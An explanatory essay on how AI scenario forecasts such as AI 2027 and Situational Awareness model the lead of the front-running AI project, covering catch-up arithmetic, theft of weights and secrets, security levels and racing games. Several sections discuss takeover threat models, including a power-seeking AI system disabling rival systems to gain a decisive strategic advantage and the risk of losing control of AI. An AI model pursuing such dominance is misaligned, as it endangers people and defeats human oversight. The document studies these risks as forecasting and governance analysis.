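# How AI scenario forecasts model the leading project's lead over its rivals

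## What a lead is and how scenarios count it

An AI scenario forecast describes a chain of events that its authors think could happen in AI development over the next few years, with specific dates and companies. In most of these scenarios, one project is ahead and the others are trying to catch up. The distance between them is the lead. It affects how long the leading project can pause to investigate a safety problem and how much a rival gains by stealing a model. Forecasters choose different figures for the lead.

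A widely read example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. It follows two invented companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, from mid-2025 through the automation of AI research to systems that outdo people at every mental task. The group presents it as "one of many possible futures". They chose the year in the title because they thought it the most likely one, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

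Co-author Eli Lifland explained the method in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. He and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and they accepted that most individual details were unlikely. They also could not just pick the most likely outcome for each month, because a shock with a 3 percent chance every month would then never appear, even though it has about a two in three chance of happening at least once over three years.

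A probability forecast gives a range of possible dates for an event, while a scenario gives only one. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate when an AI system will far exceed the best human at every cognitive task, assuming AI matches the best human coders in March 2027. Their median is April 2028, and their 80 percent interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In the story, this happens in December 2027. A scenario's lead, given as a single number of months, likewise stands in for a range of possible leads.

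The writer of a story has to be specific about the lead, though. If spies steal a model in February, the writer has to know what the thieves had before and what the owner will have by the time the stolen model is running. If a company halts work over a warning sign, the writer has to know how many weeks a competitor needs to catch up. In the story's more hopeful ending, Lifland told AXRP, the company cannot be sure that its AI systems share its goals, because it has only a few months of lead in which to test them.

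### Three units

Forecasters measure a lead in calendar months, research progress or share of compute (the computing power available to train, run and experiment with AI models).

Calendar months are the easiest measure to understand. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to the story, puts the American lead over China at around six months "in calendar time". A calendar lag of six months means that the follower has today what the leader had six months ago. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present position if the leader stopped. It can be much longer or shorter than the calendar lag when the two move at different speeds.

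A lead in research progress is the amount of improvement between two projects, however long it took. It can be measured in effective compute or in the time human researchers would need to close the gap. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines effective compute as the factor by which developers would have had to multiply an older model's compute to match a newer one, using only the algorithms of the older model's day and about three months of adaptation. To estimate research time, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the step from an AI that can do the best coder's work to one that can do the best researcher's. They give a 15 percent chance that there is no gap. Otherwise, they guess that people working without AI help on fixed hardware would take four years, with a range of 1.5 to 10. With AI systems helping, they expect the step to take about 0.3 years.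 A rival one step behind would therefore trail by about four years of research without AI help, but by less than four months of calendar time with it.

Share of compute is an input to progress, so it is a better indicator of where a project may go than of where it stands. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* has the two or three largest AI companies holding a 15–20 percent share of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from 5–10 percent, while China stays at around 12 percent and pools its chips in one national effort. A company's share is comparable to a country's only once the country pools its chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on the same estimates but counts by world region. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* can also mislead, because they track who owns the chips, and most frontier developers do not own the ones they use.

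An invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters. On 1 July a project called South finishes a model as good as the one its rival, North, had on 1 April, so North leads by three calendar months. But since April North has used its own AI systems to do research at four times the pace its staff could manage unaided, while South has had no such help. North has therefore made twelve months of progress at the unaided pace, and measured that way its lead is a year. South has also just opened a data centre, which it has not yet used for training, and now holds 20 percent of the world's AI compute to North's 10 percent, so South leads in compute. All three measurements are correct on the same day, and someone who reports only one of them can give a misleading picture of who is ahead and by how much.

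### The progress multiplier

North's "four times" is a progress multiplier, which measures how many times faster a project improves its algorithms with AI help than with human researchers alone. In AI Futures Project's example, a multiplier of 1.5 means that a week's work with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so it can be modest even when AI writes code very fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would speed up the writing of code about a hundredfold, but they estimate a multiplier of only 5. Experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to decide which ones to run.

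The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, not to growth in compute. AI Futures Project estimates that better algorithms account for about half of current AI progress. If so, a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by about a quarter, because the other half, which comes from building larger data centres, continues at the same pace.

The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human researchers, and diminishing returns still apply. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a given model every year. A multiplier of 100 would cut the halving time to 3.65 days, but if only five to ten halvings remain before hard limits, the leading project would use them up in 18 to 37 days. It could then improve its algorithms little further while its rivals caught up.

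The multipliers for more advanced systems are much less certain than the arithmetic that uses them. Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a multiplier of 25 to an AI that matches the best human researchers and 2,000 to superintelligence. In December 2025 they published a revised model and a note acknowledging that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### What a rival can take

A follower can also shorten the gap by stealing what the leader has already made. The most complete theft would be of the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and enough compute to run the model. The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. But the file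 is terabytes in size, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods behind better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, calls them "insights" and stresses how small they can be. Experts at the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, a central component of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Dean compares one kilobyte of secrets a month with two terabytes of weights and calls the difference about a millionfold, though by his figures it is about two billionfold.

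Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while stolen secrets improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if it has the chips, data and engineers to use them. The value of stolen secrets depends on how fast methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a project whose methods are a year out of date needs around three times the compute to get the same result.

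In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs to reproduce some of its abilities. This requires neither a break-in nor access to the other model's weights. RAND lists distillation among the ways of attacking a company's models, but it is also an ordinary technique that developers use on their own systems to make a cheap model imitate a slow, expensive one. A rival needs a model's outputs to distil it, so a company can close off much of this route by keeping its best model in-house.

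In the invented example, if South stole North's newest weights on 1 July, the calendar lag would fall to zero at once. Stolen secrets would take longer to help South, but it could apply them to one model after another in its larger data centre.

RAND grades a developer's security from SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker it can withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions from the 2024 study.

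| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but better access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
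| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for a race between countries, because SL4 is the first level meant to stop ordinary state espionage. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of this kind a year. RAND is more cautious about SL5, the top level. It says an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority attacks, while systems at lower levels "can likely" stop the attacks they are meant to stop.

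A developer can also hold different grades for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that guards its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2. Dean makes the same distinction and sets a test for each asset. For weights, a developer must have a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt to steal them within two months. For secrets, it must have the same chance of losing no more than one of the month's ten most valuable kilobytes. When a scenario puts a company at "SL3", the reader therefore needs to know which asset the grade refers to. The top level for secrets includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site, so a project that adopts it protects its lead but probably slows its own research.

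### Ahead of whom

A lead means little unless the rival is named. In *AI 2027*, the other American companies trail OpenBrain by three to nine months, and DeepCent trails it by about six. A lead over domestic competitors and a lead over the best foreign project can be similar in size but call for different responses. A government can end the domestic race through consolidation, which means ordering its own companies to merge or pool their compute. It has no such authority over a foreign project, so it has to stay ahead of it, sabotage it or negotiate with it. A company can also be well ahead of the foreign project but only one month ahead of a domestic competitor, and it would then lose first place if it paused for two months.

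The most extreme lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. In a multipolar scenario, several projects or AI systems of similar capability coexist and none can dictate the outcome.

A project can also have a lead in models it has not released. Early in 2026, in the story by AI Futures Project, several competitors' public models match or exceed Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model, so a comparison of released products would show no lead for OpenBrain. OpenBrain has already been using a stronger model, Agent-1, for its own research, and now releases it. A year later it keeps the next model, Agent-2, internal. Dean accordingly measures China's lag against the best models inside American companies, and expects their internal test scores to be ahead of the public ones. Real measurements mostly have to rely on released models,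 so they will understate the leader's lead if it withholds more progress than its followers do, and overstate it if the followers withhold more.

Every such scenario depends on four assumptions about the lead: how large it is at the start, how long it lasts once AI begins to speed up research, how much of it rivals can remove by theft or copying, and whether governments intervene to extend it, shrink it or merge the projects. *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027*, a variant of *AI 2027* with close rivals, and Anthropic's 2028 scenarios differ in these assumptions.

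## Formal models of how a lead grows, shrinks and gets spent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the usual gap between competitors in a technology with the length of the takeoff, his term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If rivals are months apart and the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish it before any other project starts, and may then have a decisive strategic advantage. If the takeoff lasts years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

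Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could still come to dominate during a slow takeoff. He was answering some readers who had concluded that a slow takeoff would prevent this. They expected continuous growth across many projects, with trade and theft spreading technology and coalitions forming against whoever was ahead.

He later restated his argument in a *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He describes a soft takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that for much of history a 30-year technological lead would not have been enough to take over the world, but that during and after the Industrial Revolution it plausibly would have been. The lead a conqueror needs therefore seems to shrink as progress speeds up. If progress becomes another 10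 to 100 times faster, the lead needed falls from 30 years to between 0.3 and 3 years, and technological leads of that size are fairly common. A company that began a soft takeoff with such a lead and kept it for a few years might be able to dominate everyone else.

Kokotajlo used the same review to withdraw the claim that the leader would probably keep its lead. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. His analogy is two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leading project makes only 10 percent of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90 percent from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance grows slightly, while the lead in seconds shrinks a great deal. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, a stock of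 secret ideas that gave a three-year lead now gives a lead of about four months.

That correction matters only if power depends on a lead in time. One reader asked whether power might depend instead on a lead in ideas, which general acceleration would not erode. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". Another reader argued that spying and leaks are social processes that may not speed up along with research, so a fast-moving leader could keep more secrets. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but did not know whether it would help enough. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom the other side often cited, accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that a company could take over a government by lobbying. He still thought that doing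 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company. His toy model does not include compute as a separate factor, and he had not worked out what happens if ideas get harder to find.

### The arithmetic of catching up

Progress multipliers make it possible to put numbers on the two cars. Suppose a follower has a calendar lag of L months, and the leader's multiplier over those months averaged m. In that time the leader has done L × m months of human-pace research. If the leader now stops and the follower works at a constant multiplier f, then:

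catch-up time = L × m / f

Suppose a follower is two months behind, and the leader has a multiplier of 25 and the follower a multiplier of 10 (both from *AI 2027*). The gap is 2 × 25 = 50 months of human-pace research, which the follower needs 50 / 10 = 5 months to close. If the follower instead retraces the leader's path at the leader's speed, it needs only two months, because that is how long the leader took.

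The right answer depends on why the follower is slower. If its multiplier is low only because its AI systems are two months older, those systems will improve as it catches up, and two months is the better estimate. If it is short of chips, it will still be slower once its AI is equally good, and five months is closer. A follower whose multiplier climbs steadily from 10 to 25 as it works through the 50 months of research would need about three months.

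The formula also assumes that the leader stops. If both projects continue with multipliers of 25 and 10, the leader adds 15 months of research to the gap every month, and the calendar lag grows from two months to five over the next five months. If both had the same multiplier at each stage of development, as with the identical cars, the lag would stay at two months.

This arithmetic leaves out what the follower learns from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes it. Each month the follower advances by an amount a from its own research, plus a fixed share δ of whatever gap G remains, which it picks up from the leader's work. Copying is therefore fast when the gap is wide and slows as the gap closes. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

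T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. The term δG/a compares what the follower initially gains from copying with what it gains from its own research. The more it depends on copying, the longer catch-up takes relative to its original lag, because near the end it has little left to copy and must rely on its own slower research.

Gan takes his starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the follower is four to eight months behind and needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. To make a six-month lag produce a 12-month catch-up, he has to assume that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, a figure nobody has measured. The multiplier arithmetic can also produce a catch-up time twice as long as the lag without any copying, if the follower is half as fast. The difference matters in practice because tighter security would slow the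 follower much more if it depended on copying.

Catch-up time can also fall while the capability gap stays the same. In Gan's main case, compute doubles every six months, even during a pause in which both sides freeze their capabilities. A follower that breaks the pause at the start needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it has more chips for the same remaining work. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months if it broke the pause at the start. This is shorter than its six-month lag because it has more compute than the leader had at the same stage.

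### When research yields less

A lead of 50 months is measured in research work, and how much that work improves the leader's methods depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, 50 months would make the leader's methods about 97 times as efficient as the follower's. But research effort also grew about threefold a year, so a team of fixed size could not be expected to keep up that pace. Suppose instead that the first tripling takes 12 months of research and each later one takes twice as much work as the one before. The leader's methods would then be only about 12 times as efficient, but the follower's catch-up time would be unchanged because it would still have 50 months of work to do.

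Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would go on accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which measures how strongly one quantity responds, in percentage terms, to a change in another:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

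They set the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, using a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The product then exceeds 1 only if the middle term exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research more than about 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, which gives a product of roughly 0.6, though the figure has been rising.

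If two projects have the same inputs and one stays two months behind the other, this threshold determines whether the leader's advantage in capability grows or shrinks. Above 1, growth speeds up and the advantage widens every month, although the lag stays at two months. Below 1, growth slows unless the projects add staff or chips, and the advantage shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2025 work by Eth and Davidson, for the research organisation Forethought, on whether software improvements alone could set off runaway progress. Past data suggest that better algorithms do not make the next ones easy enough to find for that to happen, so AI systems would have to add enough research effort to make up the difference.

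A shortage of compute for experiments could prevent that. Suppose it holds the leader's multiplier in the earlier example to 10 instead of 25. The gap is then 20 months of human-pace research rather than 50, and a follower that also works at 10 closes it in two months. But if the follower has fewer chips and reaches a multiplier of only 4, closing this smaller gap still takes five months.

Progress may also come in spurts if AI speeds up some kinds of research much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, total efficiency would only double, and the leader would then have to wait for progress on the other. Cunningham and colleagues also consider AI that gets much better at improving algorithms but not at most economically useful work. A project could then have a huge lead in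 AI research but little advantage elsewhere, which would be a poor basis for dominating its rivals.

The economists' models include no rival, so they leave out copying and theft. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call their estimates "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The lead as a safety budget

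A leading project can use its lead to slow down and work on safety. How much it can slow down depends on how close its rivals are and how badly it wants to beat them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off as a simple game.

In one model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

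If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, winning is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. The runner-up has no reason to cut safety as long as s − Δ is at most s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

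The size of the lead depends partly on luck and on the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the overall risk, and the table shows the results for an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
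| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the top two tend to be closer together, so the leader has less room for safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who similarly conclude that dividing an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

Less intuitively, the table shows teams taking more risks when they know more, because a team that knows it has a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners. But better information could reduce the risk in some cases. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites research in which a team that overestimates a rival puts too much into capability, and in which a team that learns it is far behind may give up.

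The game does not model time or the theft of a leader's work. Teams choose their safety levels once, so a leader cannot pause for a month, learn something and decide again. When everyone's capability is known, the most capable team is certain to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes winning probabilistic instead. A frontrunner that pauses while its rival races is still more likely than not to win if its advantage is greater than 1 − s, where s is the racing side's safety level. The paper sets s at 0.85, so the advantage must be more than 0.15 on its scale.

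Risk also depends on how careful the follower is, and being behind may make it less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A larger lead could therefore give the leader more time but make the follower more reckless. However, a game with volunteers is weak evidence about how companies or governments would behave.

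Gan's model tracks time in months, so the budget can be counted in months too. Existing AI systems carry a risk for every month they are in use, and training a stronger one adds more. Safety research reduces both kinds of risk, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the later risk to about 36 percent of what it would have been. In his main case, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader uses up its entire catch-up time by pausing for 12 months at the start of the takeoff while continuing its safety research. These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of real risk, because they rest on the AI Futures Project's judgement that an unpaced takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

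They also depend on what happens to the country that comes second. Gan's main case assumes that the danger ends for both countries once one of them completes the takeoff, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. On this assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries reduces the risk to 7 percent. If the second country instead continues to the end of its own takeoff, it can still cause a catastrophe, and the risk is 79 percent.

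A leader can also slow down without stopping completely. In the simpler version of Gan's model, it stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research, because the follower has nothing to copy once it draws level. In the main case, this would require the leader to devote only about 0.9 percent of its compute to improving capabilities, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it devoted 0.5 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. The leader could still win after being overtaken. If it paused for 36 months while the follower raced, the follower would pass it, but the leader would restart with far more compute and finish first, in month 39.6. Whether the pause had seriously harmed the leader would depend on what the follower could do while it was ahead.

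A *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* generally favours using the lead for a late pause, accepting some risk of losing control earlier in return for more time to make the eventual handoff safe. Gan places three quarters of the risk in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff, which gives some support to waiting. But he also finds that a domestic rule limiting risk each month can raise the global risk while lowering the leader's own. Such a rule slows the leader mostly near the end, which gives the follower time to catch up just when both have their most dangerous systems.

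Secrecy complicates any agreement to slow down together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay, when the firm deploys its models. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement.

### When one system can stop the others

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how large a lead the first powerful, power-seeking AI system would need to stop others from rising. They assume that it tries to disable its rivals for good as soon as it can, and that the next system tries to defend itself. The attacker wins if

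attack time < lag + defence time

where attack and defence times include planning. The length of the takeoff is not in the formula. Both systems go through one of the same length, so it delays the attack and the defence equally. This departs from Bostrom's comparison, in which the speed of the takeoff was central. Speed could still matter indirectly, by making the first system so capable that it needs less time to attack.

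The lag here is the time the second system needs to reach the first system's current level, so it corresponds to catch-up time rather than calendar lag. In the earlier example, it could be five months or two months. Suppose an attack takes four months to prepare and a defence takes two weeks. If the lag is five months, the defender is ready after five and a half months, too late to stop the attack. If the lag is two months, the defender is ready after two and a half months, and both systems survive.

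Since nobody knows these times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. If the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack 6 and a defence 3, with modest uncertainty about each, the first system almost certainly wins. If the lag averages 15, an attack 30 and a defence 3, its chance of winning is about 0.3 percent. They tentatively think attacks would be faster than defences, partly because a cyberattacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. The defender may gain the advantage when both sides invest heavily, since it can then find and fix most of the weaknesses.

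Adding more systems makes domination less likely, because the attacker has to beat every rival in time and a larger number of projects probably means a shorter lag between them. A system unsure whether it is first also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer an outcome with several surviving systems, because humanity's future would not then depend on whether a single system shared its values. Armstrong and colleagues found that more competitors usually made a disaster more likely, but they studied the race to build the first system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study what happens once such systems exist, and they accept that a long fight among several of them could cause human casualties. Their models also leave out the possibility that people refuse to build such systems at all, or detect and disable them before an attack.

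## Situational Awareness: a lead that depends on security and a government project

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is partly a forecast about whether the United States can stay ahead of China. He published it in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him from a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He runs an investment fund that trades on the forecast.

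Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hundreds of millions of such systems could then automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in one year. He expected this "intelligence explosion" to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and to produce superintelligence by 2030.

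He counts the lead in months because of that speed. He estimates that algorithms in 2024 were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so a leader two months ahead had algorithms about 1.2 times as efficient as its follower's. If ten years of progress happened in one, a two-month lead would make the leader's algorithms nearly seven times as efficient.

### Secrets before weights

In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner forecast that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, or between June 2025 and June 2026. He was less worried about model weights, because a stolen copy of GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods behind it. But companies were already working out the methods AGI would need, such as ways to keep improving models once human-written text ran short. He wanted companies to protect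 those methods years before they had weights worth stealing.

*Situational Awareness* estimates that leaked algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more compute. At a threefold gain each year, that is two to four years of algorithmic progress. It also estimates that US export controls on chips raise Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold, so leaking one year of algorithmic progress would roughly cancel the effect of the controls.

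Some people doubt that a rival could use stolen methods without the practical know-how of the engineers who developed them. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner replies that most of this know-how concerns running large training jobs, which Chinese companies had already shown they could do. He says an engineer could explain the improvements, such as a better model architecture, in an hour's call. If so, they would also be very hard to keep secret, but he points out that trading firms such as Jane Street keep their edge even though an employee could reveal it in an hour. He also thinks that only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

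Stolen weights would matter most just before an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner argues that if China took a model that could automate AI research, it could start its own explosion even if it had been far behind, and any American lead "would vanish". That claim is too strong unless China also has enough chips. Without them, it would catch up and then fall behind again. Aschenbrenner answers that China may be able to build more than the US and may take fewer precautions.

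Security also slows research. Aschenbrenner would rather see the US work at 90 percent of its speed and keep its secrets than work at full speed and lose them all. Over two years, a 10 percent slowdown would mean losing about two and a half months of progress. But *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security good enough to stop state attackers would slow research "a lot", including research on safety. If it halved the pace, two years of work would yield one year of progress, and safety research would lose some of the time that Aschenbrenner wants the lead to provide.

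### Whether China could build enough

Aschenbrenner thinks China could catch up by outbuilding the US and stealing its algorithms. By 2024 China could make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the generation Nvidia used for its A100. He estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910B cost two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance. He thinks China could afford this because making the processors is only a small part of a data centre's cost, but he is less sure how many chips China could make.

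Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. A trillion-dollar data centre would need about 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the US had in total.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his predictions, credits him with foreseeing the American power shortage. Companies now wait up to six years for large gas turbines. The shortage supports his view that the US would struggle to build, but it does not show that China would have the chips to fill its own data centres. A year after him, AI Futures Project expected China's share of the world's AI compute to stay flat through 2027.

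### How large a lead would be decisive

Aschenbrenner says that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

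He then supposes that superintelligence would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would equal the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years. A one-year lead would equal it only if progress were 20 to 30 times as fast as normal. Kokotajlo had used the same kind of scaling to get 0.3 to 3 years.

The comparison leaves out that the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a project one year ahead in AI might have little more than designs. It also leaves out that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner addresses both points by describing further inventions: robot factories that produce drones and missile interceptors, sensors that find submarines, and tiny drones that sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces.

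He also thinks that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast. The Gulf War does little to support this claim, which depends on what the first superhuman systems could do before anyone had deployed them widely, such as disabling an opponent's armed forces by hacking them.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) accepts that the first developer of AGI could in principle gain unstoppable power, but says that having an obedient AGI first would not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the matter as open. Its research questions include what a decisive advantage would look like, how intelligent a system would have to be to provide it, and whether persuasion could achieve it without force. Aschenbrenner's figures are guesses about weapons that nobody has built, and his guess of a few months has the least support.

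### What two years would buy

Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years for safety. He thinks that with a lead of only two months, the US would race through the intelligence explosion for fear of China and have no time to correct mistakes. He imagines that the leader might need to stop for six months, or give much of its compute to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A six-month delay would use a quarter of a two-year lead, but it is three times as long as a two-month lead. Even a two-year lead would give the US less than two years if China could catch up faster by copying or by using more compute, as the follower does in some of Gan's cases.

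Aschenbrenner expects two or three leading players, and he points out that Western companies would have to coordinate before they could use up any of the lead over China. This gives him a reason to want them merged that is separate from preventing espionage.

*Situational Awareness* argues that an early treaty with China would be unstable, because either side could break it and gain a decisive lead within months. It proposes that the US wait until it is clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own superintelligence work. But the essay also predicts that countries that are falling behind will have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before the lead becomes permanent. If China can see the lead growing, it may attack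 before the US offers the deal.

### When the government steps in

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the mood in Washington will turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that a government AGI project will be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. The discovery of Chinese spies in American AI companies could trigger the project. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects an arrangement like the defence department's contracts with Boeing, and thinks outright nationalisation is possible but unnecessary. He says his main claim is a prediction, but he also argues that no other option is sane.

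Situational Awareness bases much of its case on security. It cites one expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights from a private company, even one that had done everything it could to protect them, if Beijing made the theft its top priority. By the same estimate, only something close to a government project would cut the chance below 10 percent.

His dates make this difficult. He expects the secrets to leak by mid-2026, before the project starts. He says that companies probably need many years to build data centres that can stop a state from stealing the weights. A project that began in 2027 would have only a year or two before the intelligence explosion. He accepts that a late start would be far more chaotic, and that by then China might already have the secrets and the weights.

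*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts the premises in *Situational Awareness* that more investment will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but disputes that the government will therefore take over the research. The post argues that most military technologies have not followed the Manhattan Project's model, and asks which step the US could stop China from reproducing. The software that helps a model carry out longer tasks would be hard to keep from China, since a few engineers at one start-up built an effective version in a few months. If the hard step is making chips and building huge data centres, export controls might protect the lead without a merger.

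### Whether the forecast feeds the race

Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, argues that by presenting AI as a contest for national security, the essay makes the dangerous world it describes more likely, rather than only describing what is coming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that the mere possibility of taking over the world by being first could start an arms race in which humanity might lose control of AI. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) adds that it hardly matters which country wins if the winner cannot control its AI.

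In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, though Aschenbrenner's essay may not have been the cause. *The Manhattan Trap* found in early 2025 that the recommendation had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy.

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that China will take notice anyway as AI revenues soar and companies build ever larger data centres. That may be true, but it does not settle how the US should respond. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

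Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, worried that leaders who expect an existential contest within a few years could justify almost anything. He doubted AGI would arrive by 2027, because models reasoned poorly, invented facts and might run short of good data. With ten more years, governments could make progress on safety and build trust with each other, and would not need desperate measures.

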